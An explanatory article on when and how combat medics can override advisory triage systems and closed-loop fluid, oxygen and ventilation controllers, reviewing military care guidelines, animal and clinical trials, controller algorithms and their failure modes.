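# Medic Override Authority over Advisory and Closed-Loop Casualty Care Systems

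## Casualty care under fire and the two kinds of machine that assist it

Medic override authority is the power of the person treating a wounded soldier to reject, change, suspend or end what a machine recommends or does for that soldier. There are two kinds of machine. An advisory system is software that recommends a triage category or a treatment and leaves the action to a person. A closed-loop controller is a device that measures a body variable, such as blood pressure, and automatically adjusts treatment to keep it near a target value or range. Armed forces are developing both for wars in which one medic may have many casualties and evacuation may take hours or days. Most systems meant for the field are still being tested in animals or simulations.

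### The medic's training and the order of care

A combat medic is an enlisted soldier who gives emergency care close to where casualties are wounded, usually with no doctor present. The US Army has about 30,000 of them, according to *Combat Medic Specialist Training*, a course description from METC, the military's medical training campus in San Antonio, Texas. The course lasts 16 weeks and 3 days. Six weeks cover the civilian curriculum for emergency medical technicians, who hold an entry-level ambulance qualification. The rest covers lifesaving procedures, limited primary care, evacuation and triage. The course ends with a field exercise that includes a continuous 72-hour combat scenario. It only introduces care lasting many hours, a subject the Army added in 2021 because medics in future conflicts would have to treat casualties for longer, according to JBSA, the joint base that hosts the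 campus.

Graduates hold the third of four tiers of qualification in Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), the US military's standard for treating the wounded before they reach a hospital. The first two tiers are for ordinary service members and soldiers with extra first-aid training, and the fourth is for combat paramedics and other advanced providers. Even when no machine is involved, a person's tier limits what they may do. The *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026) from CoTCCC, the committee that maintains the standard, reserve full dissociative sedation for the fourth tier and allow transfusion only under an approved command or theatre protocol.

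TCCC has three phases. In the first, care under fire, the medic shoots back, takes cover and gives almost no medical care except to put a tourniquet on a limb that is bleeding dangerously. The medic generally delays airway care. The second phase, tactical field care, begins once there is some security, and most treatment happens then. The third, tactical evacuation care, takes place on the vehicle or aircraft, where the crew reassesses every injury and earlier intervention and may have oxygen.

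In the second and third phases, the medic works in a fixed order that soldiers learn as MARCH: massive haemorrhage, airway, respiration, circulation, then hypothermia and head injury. Civilian first aid traditionally began with the airway, but combat care begins with bleeding because it causes most of the deaths that treatment could have prevented. StatPearls, a medical reference work, cites a 2012 study by Eastridge and colleagues that attributed 91% of potentially survivable battlefield deaths to haemorrhage, 7.9% to airway obstruction and 1.1% to air trapped under pressure in the chest.

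### Sorting the wounded

Triage is the sorting of casualties by urgency when there are too many to treat at once. The current American scheme, in JTS/CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, has two passes. On the first, the medic separates the urgent, who are dying now and need an immediate intervention, from the nonurgent, and treats the urgent on the spot. On the second, slower pass the medic assigns one of three categories that also set the order of evacuation:

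- Urgent casualties will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment.
- Priority casualties have serious injuries that need surgery or advanced treatment, but later.
- Routine casualties have minimal injuries, or are "expectant", meaning that responders will limit lifesaving efforts and concentrate on comfort.

The scheme is recent. Older schemes used coloured tags and five categories, and responders mostly ignored them. *Triage in Action* (2025) found that nobody used the formal tools in 93% of the military mass-casualty cases it reviewed. Medics under pressure preferred a plain split between urgent and not urgent. Detailed output from triage software is of little use to a medic who will reduce it to those two classes.

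A casualty's triage category also depends on who else is hurt and on what supplies and transport remain. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) has the medic cycle through the groups until everyone has left, moving casualties up or down as they change. It also says that a casualty who would normally count as expectant may get the most attention if the others are barely hurt. JTS/CoTCCC likewise distinguish between events that responders can manage on the scene, events where evacuation must come before treatment, and events where there is not enough of either. Software that has only one casualty's vital signs therefore lacks some of the information needed to categorize that casualty correctly.

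### The chain to surgery, and what happens when it breaks

Military medicine arranges care in four levels called roles, which *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams* (Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes. Role 1 is treatment at the point of injury and at the battalion aid station. Role 2 adds emergency surgery by a small forward team, Role 3 is a field hospital with specialists and intensive care, and Role 4 is a full hospital, usually at home. Planners have tried to limit delays in early care. The "10-1-2" timeline, which *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries* describes, allows ten minutes to control bleeding, one hour to reach advanced resuscitation and two hours to reach surgery that stops the damage from spreading.

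Civilian ambulance crews routinely do better than that. *Inflammatory cytokines and neurotrauma biomarkers are acutely elevated in military combat casualties* reports that they stabilise a patient in 14 minutes on average and deliver the patient in another 11. In Ukraine, the military timeline has often failed. The Ukrainian side had an estimated 140,000 wounded and 70,000 killed over two years of combat, roughly ten times the total US losses in twenty years of the post-2001 wars, according to *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*. Because of delays, tourniquets stayed on so long that limbs suffered from lack of blood, often when the wound had not needed a tourniquet. *Standardizing Tourniquet Reassessment and Conversion Across TCCC Tiers* (2026) traces a change in American practice to that experience.

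Prolonged casualty care is field care that lasts hours or days because evacuation is delayed. *Prolonged Casualty Care Guidelines* (Remley, Loos and Riesberg, 2021) sets the US baseline, and the handbook *Prolonged Care* puts the usual window at about 6 to 72 hours after the first life-threatening injuries are stable. The Joint Trauma System's *PCC Consensus Statement* (2023) divides Role 1 by what the medic has available: a rucksack for the first hour, a truck from one to four hours, a house after that, and an evacuation platform such as a plane whenever one arrives.

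The demand for automation comes from how much a medic must keep doing over those hours. CoTCCC wants a neurological check every five to ten minutes for a casualty with a serious head injury, a fresh assessment after each unit of blood, and an attempt to replace each tourniquet with a dressing within two hours if the bleeding allows it. A casualty who cannot breathe adequately may need a medic to squeeze a bag by hand, which occupies one person completely. For a head injury without a carbon dioxide monitor, the rate is one breath every six seconds. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, add a psychological argument. They expect casualty rates unseen since the Second World War, with medics making the same hard triage decision repeatedly, and propose that decision support might reduce the lasting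 moral injury this causes. They are calling for research, and no trial has yet tested the proposal.

### Haemorrhagic shock and three numbers

Haemorrhagic shock occurs when a person has lost so much blood that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. At first, the heart beats faster and the vessels in the skin and limbs tighten, which can keep blood pressure near normal despite considerable blood loss. When these responses fail, blood pressure drops, the brain gets too little oxygen, and the casualty becomes confused, then unconscious.

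The three most important measurements are heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. A resting adult's heart rate is usually 60 to 100 beats per minute. Blood pressure is measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and given as two figures. The systolic figure is the peak as the heart contracts, and the diastolic figure is the low point between beats. An ordinary reading is 120 over 80. Some devices use a single average, the mean arterial pressure, which is roughly the diastolic figure plus a third of the difference between the two. Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A finger clip measures it, and healthy people at sea level have 95% or more.

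Lagazzi and colleagues describe a sample casualty, a 29-year-old man with a gunshot wound to the left lower chest, a heart rate of 132 and a blood pressure of 84/52, which gives a mean arterial pressure of about 63. These readings are typical of shock. A medic without a monitor can also suspect shock, because the guidelines' signs are a weak or absent pulse at the wrist and an altered mental state that no brain injury explains.

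The treatment is to stop the bleeding and give blood, preferably whole blood. CoTCCC tells medics to stop giving blood once the wrist pulse returns, the mind clears or systolic pressure reaches 100 mmHg, because higher pressure can reopen a bleeding vessel that nobody in the field can reach. For a serious head injury, the advice is instead to keep systolic pressure above 100 mmHg and oxygen saturation at 92% or more, since an injured brain tolerates neither low pressure nor low oxygen. CoTCCC also warns that finger-clip readings can mislead in shock or marked cold, which are common in the people who most need monitoring.

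### One medic, four casualties and a pump

Suppose a medic is in the back of a vehicle with four casualties, about three hours from a surgical team. The first has a chest wound, and an automatic pump is giving him blood. The second has lost a foot to a mine; a tourniquet is controlling the bleeding and he is awake. The third has a head injury and cannot follow simple instructions. The fourth has metal fragments in one arm and is talking. Two units of blood are left. A tablet receives vital signs from all four and ranks the casualties for evacuation.

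The tablet is the advisory system. Suppose it shows that the man with the missing foot will probably need a transfusion and should move up the list. His treatment and place in the evacuation don't change until the medic connects the blood or radios a new evacuation order. If the medic is busy with the head injury, the recommendation stays on the screen and the man gets no worse treatment than he would have had without the tablet. Wrong advice can hurt him only if the medic acts on it, or trusts the list and attends to someone else.

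The pump is the closed-loop controller. It takes a blood pressure reading, compares it with the target (here a systolic pressure of 100), adjusts the flow, and measures again. It does this whether or not the medic is watching, which is what makes it useful in the back of a vehicle. A medic who ignores the pump therefore lets a treatment continue, whereas ignoring the tablet withholds one.

The chest casualty's pressure now falls again. The cause could be more bleeding or a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest squeezes the heart and lungs. CoTCCC tells medics to consider a tension pneumothorax when a casualty in shock does not respond to fluid, and the remedy is a needle through the chest wall. A controller that measures only pressure cannot distinguish the two causes and responds to both by giving more blood. If the medic looks up from the head injury, they can notice that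 breath sounds have gone on one side. They can also consider that the pump is about to use the last two units of blood in the vehicle when the man beside the casualty may need one.

Some designs fall between the two kinds. Procyk's *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts* describes a closed-loop system and an intermediate one, both from the University of Pittsburgh. ReFit, the closed-loop algorithm, treats severe blood loss using readings from a catheter in an artery. Its successor, CRUISE, is "semi-closed", meaning that it helps guide resuscitation but keeps a person involved in the decision. The term doesn't specify which steps must wait for that person, and this determines whether the system adds a task for the medic in the vehicle or removes one.

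### What existed in late 2026

Regulators have authorized both kinds of machine, but for narrower jobs than the one in the vehicle. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Burn Navigator, an advisory system that recommends hourly fluid rates for burn patients. In 2016 the agency approved the first insulin pump that adjusts its own background dose for people with diabetes. The pump is used in civilian care to control blood glucose, which changes slowly, and the patient is usually awake.

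Oxygen control has reached trials in patients. SAVE-O2 AI, a randomised trial on the 2026 programme of MHSRS, the US military's annual medical research symposium, tested automatic oxygen adjustment in acutely ill adults. Closed-loop resuscitation for bleeding is at an earlier stage. ReFit has worked in animals with controlled and uncontrolled bleeding, some of them during ground or air transport, and CRUISE was a prototype in development in late 2025. Other presentations at the symposium covered the validation of a field-deployable closed-loop system for haemorrhagic shock and the safety of running a transfusion controller and an anaesthesia controller on one patient when neither accounts for the other.

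The Field AI Triage algorithm, an advisory system tested by Lagazzi and colleagues, estimates whether a casualty will need a transfusion, a chest procedure or exploratory abdominal surgery. It uses vital signs, sex, visible injuries and their cause, and an ultrasound scan if available. The team tested it on the records of 391 real patients, 76 of whom had received blood, from 37 mass-casualty events. Because the test was retrospective, medics did not see the predictions and the algorithm did not affect patients' care. The team lists use with live patients as a next step.

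The largest recent exercise was the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year prize competition run by the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA gave the $1.5 million grand prize for robotic systems to RoboScout, with DART as runner-up, and the $1 million prize for prediction software to Disruptors. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, paired custom drones with three four-legged Spot robots. Violante (2026), *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes a scenario in which a tornado has struck an open-air market, leaving 54 simulated casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. According to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, the software teams instead had to use the first five minutes of prehospital data to predict which lifesaving interventions a patient might need hours later, then update the prediction as hospital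 data arrived and adjust it to scarce supplies.

These are advisory systems in the sense used here, because the robots found and classified casualties and medics treated them. The scoring in DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gave half its weight to how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified people, 20% to the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time, and the rest to evacuation decisions. Teams earned 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. None of the five measures covered how often medics rejected a robot's classification or whether they were right to do so.

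## How fluid, oxygen and ventilation controllers work and how well they perform

A closed-loop controller has a sensor, an algorithm that calculates a new setting from the gap between the reading and the target, and an actuator, such as a pump or an oxygen valve, that applies the setting. The patient's response changes the next reading, which completes the loop. In *Automated closed-loop resuscitation of multiple hemorrhages*, Marques, Ford and colleagues (2017) built a loop for sheep from an arterial pressure gauge, a desktop computer and a 320-gram battery-powered pump developed for combat casualties.

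The patient is the least predictable part of the control loop. The same 100 mL of blood can raise one casualty's blood pressure a great deal and barely change another's, and the response changes with further bleeding or a dose of sedative. Designers have dealt with this variation in several ways, and a medic needs to know which one a pump uses to predict what it will do next.

### From a pressure reading to a pump speed

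The standard method in engineering is the proportional-integral law:

output = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error

The error is the target minus the reading, and the accumulated error is the running total of that error over time. The designer tunes the constants Kp and Ki. The first term depends on how far the pressure is from the target now, and the second depends on how far it has been from the target and for how long.

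For example, a pump might have a target mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, which *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller using whole blood* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) equates with the systolic target of 100 mmHg in military guidelines. Suppose Kp is 4 mL per minute for each mmHg and Ki is 0.5 mL per minute for each mmHg-minute, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The pump takes a reading every minute. The latest is 55 mmHg, so the error is 10 mmHg. Earlier shortfalls add up to 20 mmHg-minutes, and this one brings the total to 30. The new flow is 4 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 mL per minute.

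A minute later the pressure is 60. The error is now 5 and the total 35, so the flow falls to 20 + 17.5 = 37.5 mL per minute. If the next reading is exactly 65, the first term is zero but the pump still delivers 17.5 mL per minute. A casualty who is still losing fluid needs that steady inflow to stay at the target. With the first term alone, the pump would stop at 65 and the pressure would settle below the target. Readings above 65 count as negative errors and gradually reduce the flow, but the pump can only add fluid, so it cannot bring a high pressure down.

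Many industrial controllers add a third term for how fast the error is changing. *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* describes a bench test of that design on a mechanical rig used in place of a patient.

### Tables, fuzzy rules and test doses

A decision table is simpler. For a target of 80 mmHg in sheep, Marques and colleagues ran the pump at full speed (100 mL per minute for a 70 kg body) when mean pressure was 40 mmHg or lower. The pump ran at 80% of full speed at 41 to 44 mmHg, 60% at 45 to 49, 30% at 50 to 69 and 10% at 70 to 89, and it stopped at 90. A medic could carry this table on a card and check the pump against it. Its weakness is that it uses only the current pressure, so a casualty at 55 mmHg gets the same flow whether they are recovering or collapsing.

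Fuzzy logic takes the pressure trend into account. Rodgers, Berard and colleagues tested a US Army version in pigs (*In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, 2024). It sorts pressure into four classes, from "very low" to "at target", and the trend into five, from falling fast to rising fast. A reading can belong partly to two neighbouring classes. The algorithm then applies the rules for both and blends the results, so the flow changes smoothly instead of jumping at a boundary.

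Marques and colleagues compared the two methods in ten conscious sheep that they bled three times. Both methods held pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for only about a quarter of the time (27% for the fuzzy controller and 23% for the table). The fuzzy controller used less fluid, 26 mL per kilogram of body weight compared with 42 mL for the table. The algorithm may not explain all of that difference, because the fuzzy controller received a new reading every 5 seconds and the table every 2 minutes, and the sheep assigned to the table already had worse blood chemistry when treatment began.

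The Army's adaptive resuscitation controller infuses a known volume, records how much the casualty's blood pressure rises, and calculates the flow that should raise it by 6 mmHg per minute. If 100 mL raises the pressure by 10 mmHg, each mmHg requires 10 mL, so the next flow is 60 mL per minute. The algorithm repeats this calculation continually and infuses faster if the casualty's blood pressure becomes less responsive to fluid.

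Pittsburgh's ReFit is closer to a physician's reasoning. Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, describe a fixed opening: 250 mL of whole blood, then calcium, then a second 250 mL if the casualty is still in shock. After that the rules run in 15-minute cycles, with five minutes to treat, five to wait and five to reassess. They amount to three questions:

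1. Is the circulation insufficient? The thresholds are a mean pressure below 60 mmHg and a heart rate above 110. If neither applies, no new treatment starts.
2. Will it respond to volume? On a ventilator, each breath makes the strength of the pulse rise and fall, and a large swing suggests that the heart would pump more if it had more blood to fill it. Below a 10% swing the pump gives no fluid. Above that it gives 5, 8 or 10 mL per kilogram, depending on the size of the swing.
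3. Is arterial load, the resistance of the arteries to the blood pumped into them, high or low? If pressure is still under 60 after the first dose of clear fluid, ReFit starts norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the arteries. It reduces the drug only after a stable cycle in which a further ratio, calculated from the same pulse swings, shows that the arteries have enough tone of their own.

A medic can follow these rules and see why the pump is running. But the swing in the pulse is a reliable guide only when a ventilator controls the breathing, so ReFit in this form would not suit a casualty who is breathing on his own, like the man with the chest wound in the vehicle.

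### Fluid controllers in bleeding pigs

Snider and colleagues ran the adaptive controller's first test in live animals, using 15 anaesthetised pigs. Three died of a disturbed heart rhythm during the bleeding, before the controller was switched on. The researchers bled the other 12 until mean pressure fell to 35 mmHg, then started the controller. It used whole blood to raise pressure to the 65 mmHg target in an average of 2 minutes. After the researchers switched to a clear salt solution, it kept pressure near the target for two hours.

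The controller overshot the target by 14% on average, or about 9 mmHg. Pressure was within 5 mmHg of the target 78% of the time, or 93% if readings above the target don't count as errors. Snider and colleagues prefer the second measure because they consider overshoot a minor problem in haemorrhagic shock. However, CoTCCC's limit on transfusion is meant to keep a wound from bleeding again. The experiment could not show whether overshoot causes this harm, because the pigs were bled through a catheter and had no such wound.

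The team then bled the pigs again and let the controller use only clear fluid. It took twice as long to reach the target and needed a mean flow of 52 mL per minute, compared with 30 the first time. In some pigs more fluid no longer raised the pressure, but the algorithm has no rule for that and kept infusing. One pig's heart failed at a high infusion rate. In two others the researchers lowered the target because pressure in the large veins near the heart had risen, a warning of too much fluid. The controller did not use that measurement. The good results therefore reflect some supervision by researchers, who had an extra catheter that a medic would not have.

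All these controllers relied on a catheter in an artery, which is hard to place in the field. Rodgers and colleagues tested whether controllers could work with one reading a minute, roughly what an arm cuff can supply. In ten pigs, five for each controller, the adaptive and fuzzy designs both kept pressure from dropping more than 5 mmHg below the target at least 95% of the time. But the readings still came from the artery, taken once a minute to imitate a cuff. A real cuff on the pigs' tails was within 10 mmHg of the true pressure only 54.5% of the time. It gave no reading more than a quarter of the time, most often when pressure was low. Cuffs may work better on human arms than on pigs' tails, but they also perform badly in people with very low pressure.

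ReFit has had the more realistic test. Pinsky and colleagues cut the livers of 15 pigs, treated 12 of them with the algorithm and left three untreated. Eight of the treated pigs stayed in the laboratory, two flew by helicopter, and two rode in an ambulance for half an hour before flying back. All 12 survived to the end of the experiment, at about three hours, while two of the untreated pigs died within an hour. This comparison overstates the algorithm's benefit, because the researchers packed the livers with surgical pads and closed the abdomens of only the treated animals. The transported pigs took about as long to stabilise (42 minutes) as those in the laboratory (49 minutes), which is stronger evidence for the algorithm.

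The study's two notable events both happened during ambulance trips. As the crew moved one pig out of the ambulance, the cable carrying the pressure signal came loose. The algorithm froze, and norepinephrine kept flowing at its last dose. The device had no alarm, so the team took 10 minutes to notice. Restarting took another 15 minutes, and by then the pig's pressure was above the target. The researchers have since revised the software and secured the connection. Another pig responded so well to the first 250 mL of blood that it needed nothing more for 45 minutes. When it deteriorated, the algorithm had already moved past its blood stage and gave only clear fluid, although a second unit of blood was available. A medic trained to prefer whole blood would have had good reason to overrule that choice.

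It is not yet known whether such a system can match an expert. Pinsky's group reports that stabilisation times in an earlier pig study were similar to those of a senior critical care physician. In *Expert Care, No Expert Needed*, Ahmed at Johns Hopkins compared six pigs under automatic control with six under expert guidance. He concluded that the automatic system significantly improves survivability in austere settings, but twelve pigs in a laboratory are too few to support that conclusion.

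### Oxygen: a trial in 300 patients

The SAVE-O2 AI trial, published in August 2026, enrolled adults at four US hospitals who had acute lung illness, injuries, burns or urgent surgical conditions and needed 1 to 10 litres of oxygen per minute. The US Defense Health Agency paid for most of it. Half the patients had a device called the O2matic PRO100, which read a finger clip and adjusted the flow by itself for up to 72 hours. For the rest, nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted the flow by hand, typically after checking every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight on ordinary wards. These results are from an independent appraisal, Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026):

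| Outcome | Automatic (152 patients) | By hand (148 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (saturation 90–96%) | 85% | 63% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Oxygen used per day (median) | 2,310 L | 2,990 L |
| Respiratory failure by day 28 | 14 (9%) | 11 (7%) |
| Deaths in hospital by day 28 | 4 (2.6%) | 5 (3.4%) |

The device clearly kept patients in range for longer, mostly by avoiding too much oxygen. Dangerously low saturation was already rare with manual adjustment. No clinical outcome differed reliably between the groups, and the trial was too small to show whether the device affects deaths or respiratory failure. The device also used less oxygen, which would matter to a medic with one cylinder, but that difference could have been due to chance.

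Every patient wore two finger-clip sensors, one for the device and one for the hospital's monitors. Automatic control increased the time in range by 28 percentage points according to the device's sensor and by 14 according to the hospital's. A controller looks better when its performance is measured with the same sensor it uses for control.

The trial provides little data on overrides. The investigators did not report how often staff overrode the device or how long interruptions lasted. They had planned to report how many patients stayed on the assigned method throughout, but did not. They did report that one patient came off automatic control because of anxiety and discomfort. They had also excluded 65 people whose clinical teams could not accept the assigned method, so the staff who took part were probably more willing than average to leave the device alone. The university's announcement,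 *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), reports that patients on the device needed fewer manual adjustments. However, Critical Care Reviews found that the main article and its supplement assign the counts of daily flow changes to opposite groups, so that claim is unsettled.

One incident shows why a medic may need to override the device. While a patient slept, a poor signal from the finger clip led the device to raise the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres per minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The device's alarm sounded only in the patient's room. Hospital staff had a second clip and a central monitor as a backup, but a medic in a vehicle would probably have neither.

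### Ventilation: better readings, same outcomes

Automatic ventilation is the most complex of the three because several settings change together. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on a commercial intensive care ventilator, takes target ranges for oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* describes how the mode adjusts, breath by breath, the size and rate of breaths, the percentage of oxygen, and the pressure that keeps the lungs slightly open between breaths.

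The best recent test is ACTiVE, an international trial published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). According to NEJM Clinician, investigators assigned 1,200 critically ill adults, within an hour of intubation, to automated ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation by staff following a protocol. Automated ventilation did not increase the number of days that patients were alive and off the ventilator by day 28. Deaths and time on the ventilator also did not differ. The quality of ventilation was higher with the device, and patients had fewer episodes of severely low oxygen or high carbon dioxide, though the difference in episodes was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Earlier trials had suggested that such systems shorten time on the ventilator, but most were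 small or took place in units whose practices varied.

Both large trials in patients found better control of the measured variable but no proven gain in survival or recovery. For a medic who would otherwise squeeze a bag by hand for hours, a ventilator that does only as well as an intensive care team would be a great improvement. But ACTiVE's patients had trained staff close by, so its results don't show that the ventilator is safe to leave unattended.

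Staff also correct these ventilators for things the sensors miss. The ventilators use exhaled carbon dioxide to estimate the level in the blood, but the two can differ when a lung is injured. In the protocol for a trial in heart surgery patients, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, staff shift the ventilator's target when the level in a blood sample differs from the exhaled reading by 5 mmHg or more. Medics can make this correction only if they can analyse a blood sample.

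### What the sensors leave out

Suppose the line in the chest casualty's arm slips out of the vein and blood runs into his sleeve. In the worked example above, the reading stays at 55 and the error at 10, so the accumulated error grows by 10 every minute and the flow by 5 mL per minute. Ten minutes later, the pump is running at 105 mL per minute and has delivered about 775 mL, roughly one and a half of the two units left in the vehicle. These figures are calculated, not observed, and a real pump would have an upper limit on its flow. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a casualty who is getting no blood from one who needs more of it, whereas a medic who feels the wet sleeve can tell at once.

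Another gap is that ReFit does not treat every cause of shock. It treats lost volume and slack blood vessels, but Pinsky and colleagues warn that it does not treat a tension pneumothorax or an injured heart, so someone has to rule these out first and keep checking. A third gap is managing limited supplies, as neither of the algorithms tested by Rodgers and colleagues and by Snider's team determined when to stop using blood. Rodgers and colleagues allowed each pig at most a litre of blood, and a human operator switched the pump to clear fluid when it ran out. Snider's team switched after ten minutes at the target, to imitate scarcity, and acknowledged that this timing had no clear physiological basis.

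Hidden bleeding is harder to manage because the controller can mask it. A medic normally suspects an internal bleed when the blood pressure drops, but a pump that replaces the loss as fast as it occurs keeps the pressure on target until the fluid runs out or stops working. Until then, the warning sign is a rising infusion rate. The rate rose when Marques and colleagues bled their sheep a second and third time, and they suggest that an unexplained rise could reveal a hidden bleed or change a casualty's triage category. A display that shows pressure in larger figures than infusion rate would therefore emphasize the less informative number.

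Blood pressure can also recover while tissues still lack oxygen. In the sheep treated by decision table, lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, was already 9.6 mmol per litre when the pump started and stayed at about 11 throughout treatment. In Snider's pigs, the clear fluid given after the second bleed held the pressure but diluted the blood, reducing the share made up of oxygen-carrying red cells to 69% of its earlier level.

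The same reasoning applies to oxygen controllers. As a casualty's lungs fail, the device can hold saturation at 93% by raising the flow from 2 litres a minute to 10, and a medic who checks only the saturation will not notice the decline. SAVE-O2 AI did not test whether staff took longer to recognise deterioration when the device controlled the flow. It also excluded patients who seemed about to need more breathing support, for whom a delay would matter most.

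### Two controllers on one patient

A badly wounded casualty may need blood and sedation together, but engineers have usually designed a separate controller for each. In *Conflicting Interactions in Multiple Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Treatments*, Yin, Tivay and colleagues built a mathematical model of both treatments together from measurements in 28 sheep and 17 human adults. One proportional-integral loop gave fluid to reach a blood pressure target. Another gave the sedative propofol to reach a target on the bispectral index, a brain-activity score from 0 to 100 where lower scores mean deeper sedation.

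The loops worked against each other. Extra fluid dilutes the propofol, so the patient becomes less sedated and the sedation loop gives more. Propofol relaxes the blood vessels, so blood pressure drops and the fluid loop gives more fluid. The doses settle if the two targets are compatible. Otherwise, either the pumps reach their limits and one target is missed, or both targets are met with massive doses that push the heart's output and the resistance of the vessels to unacceptable levels. Sending each loop advance information about changes in the other reduced the swings.

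A later simulation shows that normal readings can hide the problem. In *Hemodynamic Safety Assurance in Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care*, Yin and colleagues ran a fluid controller and a propofol controller on 100 virtual patients. Each controller alone kept all 100 within safe limits, but running both together pushed 50 outside them. A medic watching only the two controlled readings, blood pressure and sedation, would have seen nothing wrong in those 50, because the typical error in both was zero. Yet their heart output peaked at an average of 8.5 litres per minute, above the limit of 7. The team then added supervisory software that could restrain both pumps and relax their targets. This kept 39 of the 50 within limits, but blood pressure was typically 5 mmHg below the level requested.

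Controller speed also matters. In *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices*, Jafari Ozoumchelooei (2026) paired fast and slow versions of a fluid controller and a sedation controller. With two fast controllers, 18% of simulated cases broke a safety limit, compared with 34% with two slow ones and 40% with fast fluid and slow sedation. Slow fluid with fast sedation was worst, at 66%, mostly because blood pressure dipped before the fluid controller could correct it. No one has confirmed these results in animals or patients, and they may not apply to ketamine, the usual sedative in the field, which lowers blood pressure less than propofol.

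In the simulations, median fluid use was at least 20% higher when both controllers ran together than with the fluid controller alone, and median propofol use was at least 75% higher than with the sedation controller alone. A medic who sees both pumps speeding up while both readings stay on target therefore has reason to suspect, without an extra sensor, that each controller is treating the other's effects, and to take manual control of one of them.

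## What counts as an override

A medic can take control of a pump in several ways, with different effects. *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)* (Johnson, 2026) presents a system that gives fluids and blood pressure drugs automatically and lets the user override it with one tap from any screen. The slides do not specify whether the tap stops the pump, holds it at its current rate or opens a menu for a new target. Each of these would give the chest casualty in the vehicle a different flow of blood a minute later.

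### The edges of the definition

An override is a human act that rejects, changes, suspends or ends what the system recommends or does. The act must be directed at the system, because almost anything a medic does for a casualty changes what a controller does next. If the medic tightens a tourniquet, blood pressure rises and the pump slows down, but the medic was treating the bleeding and has not overridden the pump.

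Silencing an alarm is not an override, because it does not change the treatment. In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, a poor signal drove the oxygen device to 15 litres per minute, and silencing its alarm would have left the flow at that rate.

A fallback is not an override either, because the device starts it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. A device can also hand over control without a fault. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a controller alert the clinician to take over when fluid does not have the expected effect. Both events are takeovers, and an override may follow. In one of FDA's examples, a pump loses its sensor and continues to give a drug at a preset rate. A medic who changes that rate is overriding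 the device.

Ignoring advice is hard to distinguish from rejecting it. If the tablet recommends a transfusion for a casualty who has lost a foot and the medic never looks at the screen, the casualty gets the same treatment as if the medic had pressed "reject". But pressing "reject" shows that the medic considered the advice, whereas a missing response may only mean that the medic was busy with a head injury. Logging missing responses as disagreement would overstate how often medics disagree with the tablet.

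### Six forms, and what a designer must settle for each

For each form of override, a designer has to decide which variable it affects, what bounds apply, how long it lasts and what ends it. The table gives one possible set of answers, with illustrative values, for the pump and tablet in the vehicle.

| Form | Variable affected | Bounds | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | One piece of advice about one casualty | Advice on other casualties stays | Until the readings change materially | New advice |
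| Changing a target | The pressure the pump aims for | 80–110 mmHg systolic | Until the medic changes it again | A new target or the end of treatment |
| Fixing an output by hand | The flow | Zero to the pump's safe maximum | 10 minutes, renewable | The medic returns to automatic control |
| Pausing | The controller's adjustments | A stated flow during the pause, possibly zero | A few minutes | The medic resumes, with a reminder if they forget |
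| Stopping | The whole automatic treatment | None; always available | Indefinite | A fresh start with a new target |
| Lifting a safety limit | A cap on flow or total volume | A higher cap that the medic cannot lift | One further dose | The original cap returns |

Clinicians may use some of these forms often and others hardly at all. Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery*, studied a fluid controller in 25 patients at a California hospital. The controller gave 100 mL doses to maintain the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat, and the anaesthesia team could intervene at any time. It gave 214 doses. The teams halted 34 doses that the system had started and gave 18 of their own through the system. They left the target at its default 92% of the time, never chose either of the two extreme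 targets, and never used the continuous infusion provided for emergencies. A single "override rate" would combine the 34 decisions to give less fluid with the 18 to give more. These were civilian patients in planned surgery with an anaesthesia team present, so the counts do not predict what a lone medic would do.

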